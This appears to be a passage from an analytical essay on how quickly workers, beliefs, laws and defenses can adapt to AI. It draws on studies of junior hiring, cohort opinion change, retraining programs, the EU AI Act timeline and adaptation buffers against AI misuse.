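This is nearly the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators. So far, older workers in jobs exposed to AI have mostly kept them, while newcomers have had trouble getting hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from books and courses, more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with practice, which new graduates mostly lack. In line with this, employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people used Claude mainly to hand over whole tasks. It was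 flat or rising where people used Claude to help with their own work.

Employers give some support to this account. According to NACE's *The impact of AI on the early career labor market*, just over a quarter of employers in a 2026 survey said AI had reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do.

A fall in hiring also makes the replacement calculation inaccurate, because it depends on employers replacing everyone who retires. For example, in an occupation with 40,000 workers, of whom 1,000 retire each year, hiring 1,000 beginners a year would make newcomers 25 percent of the workforce after ten years. If employers hired only 500 a year, the occupation would shrink to 35,000 and newcomers would make up about 14 percent. Twenty years later, there would also be too few experienced people to replace those who retire, unless AI could do their work by then.

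No single firm has much reason to keep hiring beginners. A company that trains one pays for the training and takes the risk that the person turns out badly, but any competitor can hire the beginners who prove able. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites a field experiment that found this problem, which leads firms to hire fewer beginners than would be best for the economy. AI strengthens the temptation to hire fewer if a senior employee can manage with a chatbot instead of an assistant.

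### AI or remote work

Lambert and Schindler doubt that AI is the main reason for the fall in junior hiring. They blame working from home, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. In one study they cite, software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18 percent more feedback. The jobs people can do at home are largely the ones AI can help with, so in a study that measures only exposure to AI, the effect of remote work may look like an effect of AI.

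A study of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia found that high exposure to AI and to remote work, measured separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the study included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

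The timing also supports them. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the junior share started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. According to EPI's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

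Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably reply that the gap also appears in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations fell only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method on payroll records and still found an effect of AI, so the disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined "junior" by role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

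Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the work that college prepares people for, in which case the adjustment would remove part of its real effect. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey showed a gap of about 2 points, too small to rule out chance, while the payroll sample showed 13.

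We can't yet tell from the figures how much of the fall is due to AI. Remote work, or something else that began before ChatGPT, probably started it. But remote work doesn't explain as well why the gap kept widening into 2026, long after people began working from home, unless employers were very slow to react. Lambert and Schindler's hiring data also end in 2025, and they say their findings don't rule out strong effects of AI on work. AI may well have caused part of the recent widening, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no causal claim.

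What would help young workers depends on the cause of their difficulties. If the cause is remote work, managers could learn to train beginners remotely or bring them into the office more often. If it is AI, the problem will probably get worse as AI improves, and better management alone won't solve it. The damage is limited so far. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among recent graduates at a little over 5 percent, which is higher than before.

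### Skills that change again within a career

In both transitions that Adão and colleagues studied, new workers had decades to benefit from what they had learned. A machinist who trained in 1905 could still use much of that training in 1935. Workers may not have that long with AI, because the next model may be able to do by itself a skill that complements the current one.

In the earlier example, training cost $100,000 and raised pay by $10,000 a year. At an interest rate of 2 percent, recovering the cost takes a little over 11 years. If the skill loses its value after five years, training is a bad investment even for a 22-year-old, unless the new jobs pay at least $21,000 more a year. Young workers then have the same reason not to train that older workers have always had, because a long working life no longer helps them recover the cost.

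Replacement also stops working as a way to spread skills when they change quickly. If the required skills changed every five years and only newcomers learned the latest ones, the share of the workforce that was up to date would reach only 12.5 percent before each change, then fall to zero. Workers would have to keep learning throughout their careers, or employers would have to do without the skills.

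The rapid spread of a technology causes trouble even when workers' skills have to change only once. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models an economy where displaced workers need retraining but only a limited number can get it at a time. If AI spreads faster, the same number of people lose their jobs in less time, the waiting list for retraining grows, and some people permanently stop looking for work. Suppose a million people need retraining and there are places for 100,000 a year. Nobody waits long if the job losses are spread evenly over ten years, but if they all happen within two, the last people to be retrained wait about eight years.

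Young people who choose careers by current wages can also choose badly. A student who chose programming in 2019, because developers earned well and employers couldn't find enough of them, would have graduated in 2023. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* shows that employment in such exposed occupations has held steady or grown among older workers but not among the young. The student responded to lifetime prospects, as in the model, but those prospects changed within four years.

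General skills are the best protection against this, and they are what Whitehead wanted schools to teach. Someone who can judge whether a contract is sound, or find out what a customer actually needs, can work with several generations of AI without starting again. But much of that ability is tacit, and people usually acquire it by first doing simpler work under someone who already has it. A law firm that gives its routine drafting to AI would have to find another way for its young lawyers to learn to judge contracts, and pay for the time it takes.

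## How beliefs and customs change between generations

To adapt to a technology, people have to learn new skills and also decide whether to let a machine grade an essay, diagnose an illness or keep a lonely parent company. Their answers depend on their beliefs and customs. If adults rarely change such views, premise 4 could be true of beliefs even where workers retrain quickly.

### Generations and cohorts

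The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the classic account of generations in an essay that Jureit (2017), in *Generation*, dates to 1928. He argued that people born in the same years form a generation only if they also live through the same events while young, so the young people of China and Germany around 1800 did not belong to one generation. Early experiences matter most because people interpret later ones in light of them, even when they rebel against what they first learned. Mannheim thought that people begin at about 17 to question what they have absorbed. A 50-year-old who lives through the same war or invention as a 17-year-old fits it into an existing view of the world.

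Mannheim also imagined a society whose members lived forever. It would tend to keep its first ideas, and its people would have to learn to forget. Real societies have newcomers, who meet the inherited culture without having built their lives around it. Jureit notes that Mannheim saw their constant arrival as an explanation for the fast social change of his time. But he suspected that if change became too fast, age groups would not have time to form their own outlook.

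The demographer Norman Ryder preferred to study cohorts, which are easier to count because they need only a shared date. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder 1985, first published in 1965), he calls the turnover of a society's members "demographic metabolism". Each new cohort may threaten stability, but it also gives the society a chance to change.

### How opinion shifts when nobody changes their mind

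Suppose that adult life runs from 20 to 80, that the six ten-year age groups are equal in size, and that everyone keeps the same opinion for life about letting AI systems teach children. The figures below are invented:

| Age group | Approve now | Approve ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 90% | 90% |
| 30s | 80% | 90% |
| 40s | 60% | 80% |
| 50s | 50% | 60% |
| 60s | 30% | 50% |
| 70s | 20% | 30% |
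| All adults | 55% | 67% |

Each group has moved down one row, the oldest has died, and a new group has come of age with 90 percent approval. The total rises by (90 − 20)/6, or nearly 12 points, although nobody who was an adult on both dates has changed their mind.

The same model shows how fast opinion can change through generational replacement alone. If every newcomer approved and everyone who died disapproved, approval would rise by 100/60, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. That is 5 points in three years and 50 in thirty. When opinion moves faster than this, some people must have changed their minds.

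American views on interracial marriage changed slowly enough for cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, to explain most of the shift. In 1972 more than 40 percent of adults supported a law against such marriages. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, dropped the question. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, attributes about 85 percent of the change to cohort replacement.

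That percentage depends on a statistical model, because a survey can't fully separate the effects of age, date and year of birth. Anyone who was 60 in 2020 was born around 1960, so their answers could reflect being 60, living in 2020 or growing up in the 1970s. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by surveying the same people repeatedly.

### How settled adults' views are

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses 183 measures of attitudes and behavior from the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, three groups of adults each answered the questions three times over four years.

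Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of how people answer. In the first, people update their views, so the latest answer is the best guide to the next one. In the second, people have settled views and stray from them only briefly or by mistake. The average of the two earlier answers is then the best guide. One equation covers both cases:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

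Here α is a constant and β measures how consistent people's answers are. If views are settled, the first two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes last, φ moves toward 1. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were only noise, about half of those people, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact, 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

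For 75 of the 183 measures, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change. For most of them, less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change in two years. Even if they had all moved in the same direction, opinion would have shifted by less than half a percentage point a year, compared with well over a point a year from replacement in the invented example.

Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change in 108 measures, and for 86 of these they found no consistent difference between younger and older adults. Views on whether aging parents should live with their children changed more often among older people, who had more reason to think about it. Whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, and whether they think others can be trusted, showed no lasting change after the age of 30.

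If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ doesn't reflect it. A shock that reached the whole population at once, as a new technology might, could therefore change minds without appearing in these results. Four years is also a short time, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that studies which follow people for longer have found changes in their attitudes and values after major life transitions. Losing an occupation to AI might be such a transition for many people.

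### Views that changed within years

Gay rights are the clearest exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data, with lasting change on all six questions. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40 percent in 2009 to 64 percent in 2017. Generational replacement could have added at most about 13 points, even if every newcomer had been in favor and everyone who died had been opposed. At least about 11 of the 24 points must therefore have come from people who changed their minds.

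Kiley and Vaisey think this happened because the issue was prominent and political leaders changed their positions. Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage, and some Republican leaders followed. Support for legalizing marijuana also grew considerably in recent years, but mainly through cohort replacement rather than individuals changing their minds.

Lasting change was also more common in public behavior than in private attitudes. A person who starts going to church makes friends there, which gives her a reason to keep going. Switching parties can involve a public registration, and a new gun owner has a gun in the house. If this applies to AI, adults may adopt new habits at work well before they change their opinions about what AI should be allowed to do, because colleagues and software reinforce those habits.

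Premise 4 is a fair description of how most American attitudes changed in this period, especially views on race, gender and the family, but it does not limit how fast attitudes can change. AI is already prominent enough that some opinions about it could change the way opinions about same-sex marriage did. Many people also have no settled view of AI yet, and forming a first opinion is probably easier than giving up an old one.

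### Whether science advances one funeral at a time

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If even scientists, whose job is to follow evidence, had to be replaced before new ideas could spread, other people would probably struggle to change their beliefs too.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the remark on the life sciences. The study identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. An algorithm that compares the content of papers, ignoring who wrote or cited them, found the 3,076 small subfields in which these researchers had recently worked. The study then compared these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent researchers had lived.

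After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and within five years this made up for the loss. The increase was largest among the most influential papers, with the number in the top 1 percent by citations rising by about 38 percent. The new papers dealt with the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent ideas and mostly did not build on the star's work.

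Stars rarely seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. There is also some evidence that fewer outsiders entered when the star's collaborators held influential positions, so a star's death did not always open the subfield to them.

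These results only partly support Planck's remark. The death of a leading figure did let new ideas in, but they came mostly from established scientists in neighboring subfields rather than from a new generation. Earlier studies had also found little support for the claim that older scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. The influx of new ideas occurred mainly in subfields whose stars died relatively young, so ordinary turnover at the end of a career may matter less than Planck's remark implies.

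Science as a whole did not clearly gain either. The newcomers published no more in total than before, because they wrote less in their old subfields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields organized differently, such as particle physics, where research depends on expensive shared equipment. Still, their evidence counts against the strict form of premise 4. An institution can sometimes take up new ideas as soon as a few people at the top leave, without waiting for everyone else to be replaced.

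### Learning from elders, peers and children

In *Culture and Commitment* (1970), the anthropologist Margaret Mead distinguished three kinds of culture by who learns from whom. In a postfigurative culture, children learn mainly from their elders and expect to live as they did. In a cofigurative culture, people learn mainly from others of their own age, as the children of immigrants often do when their parents' experience doesn't fit the new country. In a prefigurative culture, adults also learn from the young. Mead thought the world was becoming prefigurative because everyone who had grown up before the Second World War was like an immigrant in the world that followed.

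She didn't measure how common each type in her scheme was. But the scheme exposes a gap in premise 4. If the young can teach their elders, a society can benefit from a new generation long before that generation takes over. A ten-year-old, for example, can teach a grandmother to make video calls in an afternoon.

With AI, however, the young may have less to teach. ChatGPT became available to all ages on the same day in 2022, so a 20-year-old student has had no longer to use such systems than her parents have. She may be quicker to experiment, but nobody yet knows how people usually fare after twenty years of relying on AI.

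Models of cultural evolution explain why people might shift from one of Mead's types to another. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed a broad theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a simpler model in 1988. In these models, people can copy others, which takes little effort, or find things out for themselves, which takes time and leads to mistakes but reflects present conditions.

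Let the right behavior be worth b, let finding it out oneself cost c, and let u be the probability that conditions change between one generation and the next, so that the old behavior becomes useless. Someone who learns alone gets b − c. Someone who copies a parent who had the right behavior gets b × (1 − u) on average. Copying is therefore better only if

u < c/b.

If b is 10 and c is 3, copying does better than learning alone when the probability of change is below 30 percent per generation. At 10 percent, a copier gets 9 on average and a solitary learner gets 7. At 50 percent, the copier gets only 5.

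Suppose important changes arrive at random, on average once every T years. If parents learned something 30 years before their children need it, the probability that it is out of date by then is 1 − e^(−30/T). If a friend learned it one year before, the probability is 1 − e^(−1/T).

| Average time between important changes | Parents' knowledge is out of date | A friend's year-old knowledge is out of date |
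|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 6% | 0.2% |
| 84 years | 30% | 1% |
| 20 years | 78% | 5% |
| 5 years | Over 99% | 18% |
| 2 years | Nearly 100% | 39% |

With these values, copying parents is no longer worthwhile when important changes come more often than about once in 84 years, roughly a long human life. Whitehead put the threshold at nearly the same point without mathematics, though the 84-year figure would change with a different value of c/b. Copying friends remains worthwhile until changes come more often than about once in three years. As change speeds up, people therefore do better to learn from their peers, as in Mead's second type, and eventually to experiment for themselves.

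Rogers found that copying also becomes less useful as it spreads. Copiers depend on others to discover what works, and as they become more common, more of them copy people whose knowledge is out of date. In the example with a 10 percent probability of change, copying spreads until about 74 percent of people do it. By then a copier gets 7 on average, the same as someone who learns alone, so the population is no better off than if nobody copied. Boyd and Richerson later showed that copying does make a population better off if people do it selectively, for example when trying things for themselves would be difficult or inconclusive.

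The model's assumption that a change makes everything parents know useless is too strong. Learning from elders can fail for some kinds of knowledge and still work for others. A father's advice about a particular career may be out of date by the time his daughter needs it, but what he taught her about keeping promises or reading a difficult text probably isn't.

### Cultural lag and future shock

The sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that technology usually changes first and the customs, beliefs and laws that depend on it change later. In one of his examples, machinery was injuring growing numbers of American workers from about 1870, but most states passed laws to compensate them only after 1910. If inventions come faster while customs adjust at their old pace, unsolved problems should pile up.

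Cases like this one support Ogburn, as does Paul David's account of factories that kept their old layout for decades after electric motors arrived. The general theory is harder to test because someone has to decide when a society has finished adjusting. People who disagree about what television did to family life will also disagree about whether families have adjusted to it. Customs can also change before the technology does. French couples began to have fewer children in the late eighteenth century, well before modern contraceptives or large-scale industry. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved much faster than opinion on interracial marriage had, so there is no standard pace of adjustment for predicting how long customs will take to catch up with AI.

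In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler argued that too much change in too short a time would overwhelm individuals, leaving them disoriented, physically ill and unable to make sensible decisions. He relied partly on a scale by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, which assigns points to life events, such as 100 for the death of a spouse and 50 for marriage. People with higher scores tended to fall ill more often afterward. But in a study of about 2,500 American sailors, the correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in illness.

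The scale also measures bereavement, divorce and new jobs rather than the pace of technology. Later research suggests that unwelcome events do most of the harm, which counts against Toffler's theory that change itself is harmful. Most people have taken up personal computers, the internet and smartphones since 1970 without the general breakdown he feared. AI might still harm people by taking away their work or status, but the cause would be the loss itself, which could hurt just as much if it came slowly.

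Toffler's idea of overload is better supported when applied to public attention. Kiley and Vaisey point out that only a few issues at a time can be prominent enough to change many adults' minds. Same-sex marriage was a single yes-or-no question that Americans argued about for years, whereas AI raises questions about jobs, schools, courts, medicine and friendship all at once. If the public spends three years arguing mainly about AI and jobs, it may well reach a new view on that, while most adults' ideas about AI teachers and companions stay roughly the same.

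## Whether adaptation can be made faster

People have adapted to some dangers within a year, long before a new generation could grow up and take over. Premise 5, that no faster means of adaptation will make up the difference, therefore needs a reason why the methods they used would fail with AI or come too late.

### Whether people now adapt sooner

The Roots of Progress blog essay *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?* argues that people who worry about accelerating change wrongly assume that the speed of adaptation is fixed. Scientists now monitor so much of the world that they often notice problems early, and modern communications, transport and factories help people respond. The essay compares two industrial poisons. White phosphorus, which match factories used from 1830, rotted workers' jaws, but most countries didn't ban it until about 1912. Radium paint, which makers of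 glowing dials used from about 1914, had similar effects and went out of use by 1960 or 1970. The response to radium took at most 56 years, compared with more than 80 for white phosphorus.

The author says these examples were the first that came to mind. Several of the others show that rich societies suffer less from a shock, which isn't the same as changing sooner. The Irish potato blight of the 1840s killed a million people, and nothing comparable has happened recently in a developed country. In another of the essay's examples, chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit them. Thirteen years was fast enough to prevent most of the harm, but many forecasters expect AGI in much less time.

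Covid-19 vaccines are a better example of speed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, took about four years to develop in the 1960s. Researchers had already spent years on related viruses and on the new vaccine method, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Most people also had to do little more than turn up for an injection.

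Smoking shows how slow a response can still be. Researchers in Britain and America published strong evidence linking it to lung cancer in 1950. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, but England didn't ban smoking in enclosed workplaces until 2007. Millions of people had to give up a habit, and a large industry stood to lose money. AI at work is more like smoking in that many people would have to change what they do every day. Some of AI's effects may also take years to appear, however closely scientists watch for them.

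The essay makes a stronger claim too, that people have become better at adapting even relative to the pace of change. A simple formula helps to test this:

unfinished adjustments = important changes per year × years needed to adjust to each.

If an important change comes every 20 years and takes 40 years to absorb, a society is dealing with two at a time. If one comes every two years and takes ten to absorb, the society is dealing with five, even though it adapts four times as fast. The essay gives good reasons to think that societies now absorb changes faster. It doesn't show that this speedup has kept pace with the rate at which changes come, and AI could raise that rate a great deal.

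### A century of events in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

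If technology advanced ten times as fast and people also thought, talked and voted ten times as fast, history would reach the same place sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about uneven acceleration, in which only technology speeds up. They compare this to a century of normal technological progress during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Fixed schedules make the problem worse. If technology advanced ten times as fast as before, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of change at the old pace, and a three-year court case would contain 30. Even in the Covid emergency, the committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration did not meet until about a month after Pfizer and BioNTech announced their trial results, perhaps partly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

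The missile crisis is a slightly misleading example. If technology alone sped up, ships and diplomats would still move at their usual speed, so the crisis could still take 13 days. The greater danger is that another crisis would begin before the first had ended, as the formula for unfinished adjustments implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computer science, so doctors might have more time to adjust than programmers.

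### Which problems can wait for better AI

AI that speeds up change could also help people cope with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some work can wait for such help. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, a researcher who searches by hand today will find them only a few years sooner. Most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can also wait, because the technology will probably come late. But relying on AI's help later assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend.

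Other problems arise before AI is good enough to solve them. A politician or company head could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the better AI that came later. AI could also mislead voters before anyone has AI that can reliably protect them.

Some opportunities to prepare close before the problem arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need years to learn a subject. Early rules can also last. The main treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by about 2027. Agreements to share wealth are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of controlling all the wealth that superintelligence creates. A guaranteed 20 percent share is worth the same on average and carries no risk, so most governments should prefer it. Once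 a rival has won, it has no reason to offer that share.

Better preparation could let governments use AI sooner. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive posts in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. New procurement rules and staff training would help, but both take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for action, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed trigger, each advance may look too minor to justify an emergency response.

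Some delays exist for a good reason. AI can draft a regulation in minutes, but the people affected by it still need a notice period to read it and object. A legislature can decide in advance when a shorter period is acceptable, which is much easier than arguing about it during a crisis.

### Retraining and the cost of losing a job

Retraining is the most obvious way for adults to adapt within their own careers. But losing a job often does lasting damage. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews studies in which displaced workers' earnings stayed lower for more than a decade. In one, displaced workers had unstable incomes for 15 to 20 years and were more likely to die early. In another, people aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

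Workers' later earnings also depend on the kind of job they move to. Those who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never caught up.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, compares people who took 1.9 million training courses that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only help finding a job. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 from 2022 to 2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to workers moving into less exposed work.

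An extra $3,000 a quarter would pay for a $20,000 course in less than two years. Short courses can therefore be worthwhile even if the skill soon loses its value, unlike the $100,000 training in the earlier example.

In an earlier version of the study, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. They also found that the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers, so training might pay much less if AI displaced many people at once and employers had plenty of applicants.

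*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is more pessimistic about the same government program. It analyzed more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and their wages may have risen partly because they had joined at an unusually low point. Hyman and colleagues guard against mistaking such a recovery for an effect of training, because their comparison group, people who received only job-search help, was also at a low point. The two studies measure exposure differently, and the larger set of records probably includes many people who took no course. Training can clearly help some workers, but the program as a whole hasn't reduced participants' exposure to automation.

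Neither study says much about lawyers or translators. According to Brookings, most participants in American public retraining have low incomes.

The scale is also small. If the 1.9 million courses are most of what the program paid for, it trained about 146,000 people a year. At that rate, it would take about 42 years to train once each of the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre count as both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to change jobs. Governments could pay for many more places, but they would also need to find more teachers.

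### Which workers could cope

To identify those 6.1 million people, Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity, or how well workers could manage changing jobs. It combines their savings, the transferability of their skills, the number of jobs nearby and the share of older workers in their occupation. The index covers 356 occupations and about 96 percent of the American workforce.

Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of about 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity. Many are managers or professionals with savings and transferable skills. The 6.1 million with the least capacity work mainly in clerical and administrative jobs. They make up 4.2 percent of the workforce and are especially common in college towns and state capitals in the Midwest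 and the Mountain West.

These figures are reassuring about ordinary layoffs but less so about a sudden, widespread change, because skills transfer best to similar jobs, and AI may affect those jobs too. A financial analyst could normally become a management consultant, but perhaps not if firms needed fewer of both. One study in the review found that workers with bachelor's degrees lost about 20 percent of their wages after displacement, compared with 3 percent for people who hadn't finished high school. Savings give people time to look for work but don't restore the value of the career they lost.

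### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how slowly a broad law can take effect:

| Step | Date | New date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | |
| Law enters into force | August 2024 | |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | |
| Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
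| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Under the new dates, which the National Law Review reported in July 2026, the main duties for hiring systems will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, and those for medical devices more than seven. Legislators were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original text lacked. Companies also needed technical standards showing them how to comply, but these weren't ready.

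The delay for hiring systems is 16 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI will be able to handle tasks 16 times as long by the time the delay ends. Rules about how to test a system may be outdated by then, though rules about what it may be used for can still apply.

The same episode shows that the EU can move faster. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect eight months later, in July 2026. They mainly gave companies more time, but they also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. A narrow law about an obvious harm can thus apply about a year after the process begins.

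Governments act fastest when they only have to send money. In March 2020 the US Congress approved emergency payments to most households, and the first arrived in April. Similar payments could give people who lose work to AI more time to search for a suitable job, but somebody would still have to train them for it.

Legislators can also let a regulator update the details without a new law. The AI Act, for example, allows the Commission to change the list of high-risk uses. This is faster, but it gives unelected officials more power.

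### Defenses while a capability is still scarce

AI makes some dangerous tasks easier, such as hacking a power grid, and access to these capabilities tends to spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains that the best AI keeps getting more expensive to build, while any given level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing center today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping a capability scarce forever would require ever more intrusive surveillance, so she proposes using the period while it is still scarce, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

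*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three points at which the harm from an existing capability can be reduced. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details, which is avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who may open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the theft less valuable, which is a form of remedy.

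Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. People can start this cycle before the harm appears. For example, two US government research agencies funded work on protecting infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking before such tools had spread.

How long a buffer lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months across many abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier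 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The gap might widen again. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen in closed models from April 2026, and it doesn't know whether open models will match them as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that July, was still well behind the newest closed models. But criminals don't always have to wait for an open model, because they may get around a closed model's safeguards or steal the model itself.

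The time that defenders spend exposed is roughly

exposed time = time needed to adapt − (warning before the capability appears + time until it spreads).

With a four-month lag and no earlier warning, a hospital that takes three years to replace its software is exposed for 32 months. A year's warning would reduce this to 20 months. A software company that can send a fix to its users in two weeks has months to spare.

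Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by forecasting specific capabilities sooner and by delaying the release of open models for a limited time. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She thinks this approach would be better than trying to restrict access indefinitely, but she isn't confident it would be enough. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's chances.

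Her doubt seems justified. A four-month buffer is long enough to deploy existing defenses more widely, but rebuilding the computer systems of hospitals or water companies takes far longer and would have to start well before anyone knew of the particular threat.

### Months, years and generations

How quickly people can adapt depends mostly on how many of them must change and how much agreement they need. The times below are rough judgments based on the cases above and in earlier sections:

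| Kind of adaptation | Likely time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software, restricting access to sensitive systems, emergency payments | Weeks to months | A few organizations can act under powers they already have |
| Narrow laws, short training courses, a vaccine against a familiar type of virus | Several months to two years | Votes, places on courses, trials |
| Broad laws, treaties, replacing old computer systems | Three to ten years | Negotiation, budgets, testing |
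| Highly specific new skills across the workforce, settled moral views, family customs | Often decades | Mainly new cohorts |

If an intelligence explosion began before 2029, people could still complete the measures in the first two rows, but most of those in the third would have to be under way already. Premise 5 is therefore too pessimistic about defenses against known dangers and about financial help. It is plausible for careers, because retraining reaches few people and works best when employers are short of staff. The main reason for hope about careers is Adão and colleagues' history of factory work, in which older workers moved into new jobs quickly when those jobs suited their existing skills.

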